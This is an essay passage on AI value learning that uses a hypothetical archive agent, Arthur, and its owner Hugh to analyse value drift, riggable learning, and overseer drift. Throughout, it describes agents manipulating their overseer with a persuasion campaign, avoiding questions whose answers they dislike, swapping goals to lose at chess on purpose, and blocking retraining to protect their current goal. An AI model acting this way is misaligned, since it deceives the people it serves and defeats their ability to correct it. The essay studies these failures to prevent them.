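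Byrnes's companion problem, the *value drift dilemma*, is whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Without locking them in, designers can't work out what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but locking them in rules out moral growth and produces an AI that may break under the same changes.

Byrnes finds all of these options intuitively unacceptable. He describes rejecting one approach because it kept updating, then its replacement because it stopped, until he felt that no good solution could exist. He now thinks this was a mistake, because both dilemmas would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could build a powerful AI.

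He leans towards continuing to update the model rather than locking values in, mainly because people already live this way. He also thinks an AI can use foresight to preserve the values important to it. His preferred AI would first discuss the risks of more powerful AI with people, which would postpone some of the upheaval, but not all of it, because he thinks an AI could overturn its own concepts just by doing philosophy.

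The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Millions of people influence one another's values, and hardly anyone has much control over the result, whereas Arthur's labels come from one man it talks to every day. In Byrnes's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist points out that human culture has followed local incentives with barely any forethought. The human precedent suggests that people can survive continued updating, but not that the results will be good.

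### Two reversals with the same verdict

In March, Hugh rejects a policy of automatically deleting near-duplicates every month, but in April he approves it. Two of the many possible explanations show what information an updating rule needs.

In one version, Hugh learns from a friend who repairs computers that his disk is so full that the nightly backup has failed since January. In the other, Arthur persuades him, telling him only true things, because the policy would make Arthur's work easier. For three weeks, Arthur shows Hugh his blurriest near-duplicates on Sunday evenings, when he is most willing to delete things, and each time mentions how many hours he has spent sorting photographs.

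Any updating rule that uses only Hugh's verdicts must update Arthur's model the same way in both versions, because the verdicts are the same in both, "no" in March and "yes" in April. If the rule accepts the new verdict, Arthur can get policies it likes by swaying Hugh. If the rule rejects it, Arthur ignores what Hugh has learned about the backups.

The rule therefore needs a record of how Hugh changed his mind and a judgment about which kinds of change count. Simple criteria don't work well. Counting every change caused by true statements would include the changes caused by Arthur's campaign. Discounting every change Arthur causes would exclude those, but it would also exclude Hugh's new view if Arthur had been the one to discover the failed backups and tell him.

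Designers could ask Hugh which changes should count. In March he would probably accept a change of mind that came from hearing about the backups, but not one that came from a three-week campaign. In April, after the campaign, he might say that Arthur had only helped him see sense. It seems better to ask him in March, before Arthur has started on him. But the designers would then have to decide whether to freeze or update Hugh's opinion about persuasion too. He may have been wrong in March about which arguments deserve a hearing, and freezing his answer would preserve that mistake. If they let the answer change, Arthur could try to change it.

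Demski's *The Pointers Problem* discusses a proposal, probably from Stuart Armstrong, to remove manipulative influences from the AI's model before it makes a decision. Arthur would plan as if its campaign couldn't change Hugh's opinion, so it would have no reason to run the campaign. Demski thinks this is probably the best idea so far but doesn't know how to tell which influences are manipulative.

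Another problem is that if people would adopt any values the AI suggested, removing its influence leaves a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it was to suggest each. The AI may also make senseless plans. In Demski's example, Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same message and are equally easy to persuade. An AI that ignores only its influence on Sally will plan as if they will react differently, although they won't.

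### The incentive to steer one's own learning

Arthur ran its campaign because the policy would make its work easier. But Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that learning can itself create this kind of motive. An agent that learns values while it acts already has some values, and these affect what it wants to learn. It might choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, or use leading questions. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*.

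His example is an agent that can't decide whether it should bake cakes or kill people. In a version set in an archive, Arthur thinks Hugh is equally likely to want captions or deletions. Arthur has time either to caption one album, which is worth 1 if Hugh wants captions, or to clear three albums, which is worth 3 if Hugh wants deletions. If Arthur asks, Hugh will say which he wants.

If Arthur doesn't ask, its best option is to clear albums, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do the right job either way, for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But designers can easily build an agent that uses its present values to score what it will do after hearing the answer. Arthur's present values are evenly divided, so captioning one album counts as 0.5 and clearing three counts as 1.5, even when Hugh has just asked for that job. Asking then has an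 expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 from clearing albums without asking, so Arthur doesn't ask.

Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose Arthur works out from Hugh's letters that Hugh would say "captions". Asking would then certainly lead to a score of 1. If Arthur doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and clearing albums still scores 1.5, so it prefers not to hear the answer. If captioning were the easier job, Arthur would be eager to ask, and would even make sacrifices to do so.

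This happens because Arthur can predict Hugh's answer but doesn't take it into account until he gives it. Armstrong's remedy is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every possible goal *u* and every action *a*,

E[*P*(*u* is correct) after *a*] = *P*(*u* is correct) now.

Hugh's answer can still raise or lower the probability of a goal, but Arthur can't expect any action to move that probability in a particular direction. If Arthur knows that Hugh would say "captions", it must already believe that he wants captions. Clearing albums is then worth nothing, and Arthur gains nothing by not asking.

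The condition also has to hold given any further fact. Otherwise, Arthur might avoid hearing that "Hugh wants whichever job is harder". If Arthur doesn't yet know which job is harder, this statement favours neither captions nor deletions, but Arthur would still learn that it will have to do the harder one. Armstrong doesn't know how to design an agent that satisfies the full condition, and says it may be too strong to be useful.

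*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* develops related conditions using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's goal. Banking is easier, so the child can earn 10 points if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine.

| What the child expects | What the choice of parent affects | Type of learning process |
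|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Which goal the child gets, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child chooses the goal by choosing a parent | Riggable |

In an *uninfluenceable* process, as in the usual assistance game, the agent's experience is only evidence about its goal. If *R* is a goal, *μ* a possible environment and *h* everything the agent has done and seen, this means

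*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*),

where the sum runs over all the possible environments. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choices don't affect the average of the goals it may end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is also true, in the sense that the two lead to the same best behaviour, if the range of possible environments is wide enough.

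Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid-world version of this example. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided them both, so its goal stayed half banking and half medicine, and it went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own reckoning, but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Arthur would be doing the same thing if it avoided asking Hugh about a deletion because it expected him to say no.

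In another test, the mother was certain to say "banker". The agent walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money, although the detour lost it 0.4 points whichever career was right.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. The paper describes an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it normally earns a point for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point for losing instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

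The paper's remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. But it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour had people never switched it on.

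In Hugh's case, this means following the view he would have reached in April without Arthur. Arthur's campaign then achieves nothing, while the friend's discovery about the backups still counts. But this also excludes facts that only Arthur could have told Hugh. The longer Arthur works for Hugh, the harder it becomes to say what Hugh would think if he had never had Arthur's help.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious problem for Byrnes's preference for continued updating, because if Hugh can repair the process, Arthur can probably steer it too.

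### Why an agent protects its present goal

Even if designers choose to keep updating the overseer-model, Arthur may prefer to freeze it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent might evaluate a change to its own utility function. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it give itself the highest possible score for everything by typing a command.

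- An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then types the command.
- An agent that uses its present function, but doesn't realise that the change would affect its later moves, is indifferent. It might type the command by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and predicts the effects of the change. It doesn't type the command, because it would stop trying to win at chess.

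A realistic agent provably makes only those changes to itself that are harmless by its original utility function. This protects the agent from corrupting its own goal, but it also makes the agent resist correction, like the one that avoided its user to keep collecting rocks. If the designers planned to teach the agent values by changing its utility function as it learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

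This matters most if Arthur judges plans by its current model of Hugh. Suppose that model assigns a high value to albums in date order, and Arthur expects next month's training to shift that value to captions. Under the current model, a year of sorting albums is worth 100 and a year of writing captions is worth 30. Blocking the training would subtract 5, so blocking scores 95 and accepting scores 30.

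Arthur might still accept the training if the Hugh it imagines wants to be able to change Arthur's model of him. If that ability is worth another 80 points, accepting scores 110. So if Arthur can block the training, a model used as the standard keeps updating only until one version doesn't approve of the next update.

A value learner has less reason to resist updates to its model of Hugh, because learning more about him serves the goal it already has. It may still resist changes to the rule it uses to learn what he wants, according to the argument about fully updated deference.

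Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a way to remove the conflict, by extending utility indifference from shutdown to changes of goal. When an agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, its score becomes

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*),

where E(*v*) is what it expects to score on the new function after the switch, and E(*u*) is what it would have expected on the old one without a switch. If Arthur expects 100 points from its old goal and 40 from its new one, the formula takes away 40 and adds 100, so Arthur expects 100 either way. It gains nothing by blocking the update, by bringing it about, or by influencing which new goal it gets. It therefore has no reason to run a campaign to change what Hugh teaches it.

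But an indifferent agent also gives no weight to what it will value later. Arthur would destroy something it was about to start caring about for a tiny gain under its current goal. Armstrong considers this necessary to the design, though perhaps undesirable. The agent may also have no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates it, or to include that mechanism in any agents it creates.

The agent is indifferent only to changes that follow the procedure in its program. Armstrong wants it to resist illegitimate changes, so the designers still need to specify which are legitimate. If the program accepts any new verdict from Hugh, it accepts both of his April reversals.

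### Keeping the picture in touch with the person

If nothing updates the AI's model of its overseer, the model's mistakes may never be corrected. A commenter on Byrnes's March 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, raised this worry, asking what grounds the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by imagined approval, and thought people in those fields mostly wanted the approval of other real people.

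Byrnes replied that he studies this motive because anything a few people sometimes do must be possible for a brain, and that he wasn't proposing to copy it directly into an AI. Some people act on their image of themselves even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He thinks this self-image grows out of a lifetime of real approval, but that acting on it is different from planning to win more. His reply explains how such a motive can last without supervision, but it doesn't remove the commenter's worry, because a mistaken picture could last just as long.

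Regular contact with the real person might correct the mistakes. Byrnes argues both sides in his July essay. His pessimist says that people's behavior deteriorates when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, so imagined approval must need occasional real approval to support it. His optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power as Singapore's leader for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". Engineers might also be able to build an AI that needs less contact than people do. The pessimist doubts this, because the updating dilemma applies to any AI whose understanding keeps changing.

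The pessimist seems right that some contact with Hugh will always be necessary, but it helps only if his reactions are informative. If Arthur decides when to consult Hugh and what to show him, it can steer the result. Having someone else set the schedule and choose the questions would prevent some of the tricks Armstrong lists, but it wouldn't help with the redrawn photographs, because Hugh can't tell them from real ones.

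In Christiano's essay on Arbital, the current overseer decides whether to approve each change to the system, including a change of overseer. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to want its overseers to become wiser and better informed while their values stay the same. He would make the changes gradually, because small changes are easier to predict and people can use increasingly capable AI assistants to help with each one. In the archive case, Hugh as he was in March would decide whether Arthur should start answering to Hugh as he is in April, and could refuse if he found out about Arthur's campaign.

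The source becomes less reliable over many changes. If each overseer agrees with the previous one on 99% of questions, and the disagreements are independent and never cancel out, the overseer after 100 changes agrees with the original Hugh on about 37% of questions. Each overseer approved of a small change, but the original Hugh might have rejected the combined result. Some of the difference could be moral growth, but we can't tell how much from the approvals alone.

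Christiano also warns that if Hugh specifies the wrong overseer by mistake, that overseer has a reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from noticing and fixing the mistake. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify Hugh will probably fail harmlessly, because it is unlikely to produce a different mind as capable as Hugh's. This is plausible for a garbled specification, but less reassuring for an overseer who has drifted away from Hugh in small steps and is still capable.

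Byrnes hopes the AI's own foresight will prevent this kind of drift. His pessimist imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow society's norms. It might slowly change the norms until they allowed it to fill the universe with nothing but pleasure. His optimist replies that the AI's respect for norms needn't be short-sighted, so the AI could notice that it was gradually shifting people's judgment and object.

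A commenter on the essay suggests an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead. The AI could then refuse a change that would eventually lead to torture, because torture is bad. The commenter adds that the AI shouldn't use the same reasoning to protect an arbitrary concept left over from the start of its training. To avoid this, it would need a decent starting point and some motivation to defer to feedback from real or modelled people.

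The commenter's warning matters because an agent that predicts the results of a change and judges them by its present values reasons like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. Such an agent protects its mistakes as effectively as its good values. Foresight is therefore safest for values that people have already examined carefully, such as the belief that torture is bad. For less certain values, Arthur could give Hugh its predictions and let him decide. Before the April update, for instance, it could describe what the archive would probably look like in five years with and without the new policy. Hugh would know more when he decided, although Arthur would still have chosen what to tell him.
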